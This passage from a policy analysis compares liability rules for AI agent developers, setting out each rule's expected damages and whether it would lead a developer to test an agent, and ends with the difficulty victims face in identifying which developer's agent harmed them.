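| Product liability that counts missing tests against the developer | 50% | $10 million | Yes |
| Liability for hacking without reasonable safeguards | 50% for hacking, 20% for other harm | $10 million or $4 million | Only if the flaw could lead to hacking |
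| Liability where a person would be liable | 70% | $14 million | Yes |
| Strict liability for catastrophes only | 20%, because the harm is below the threshold | $4 million | No |
| Immunity for publishing documents | 0% | $0 | No, unless the documents must include the test |
| Immunity for a certificate that requires the test | 20% without the certificate | $4 million | No, it goes without the certificate |

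Certification fails in the example because current liability is too weak. The developer would have to spend $8 million to avoid $4 million in expected damages. If certification were added to a rule that exposed the developer of an untested agent to $14 million, the developer would seek the certificate, but it would have tested the agent anyway. The certificate would then mainly protect it from mistaken verdicts and from liability for harm that the test couldn't detect.

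The strict rule for catastrophes would lead the developer to test if the same test could also reveal a flaw with a 1% chance of causing a $5 billion disaster. If victims had a 90% chance of winning and the developer could pay, that flaw would add $45 million to its expected damages. The test might then reveal the smaller flaw as well.

All of these results depend on victims knowing whose agent harmed them. If only one in ten could find out, the developer's expected damages would be just $1.4 million even under the rule that gives victims a 70% chance of winning, so the developer would skip the test. Few of the proposals deal with this problem directly. The institute's product liability bill would make developers keep logs for six years, but if an unknown agent emptied someone's bank account, the victim would still have to work out which developer's logs to ask for.
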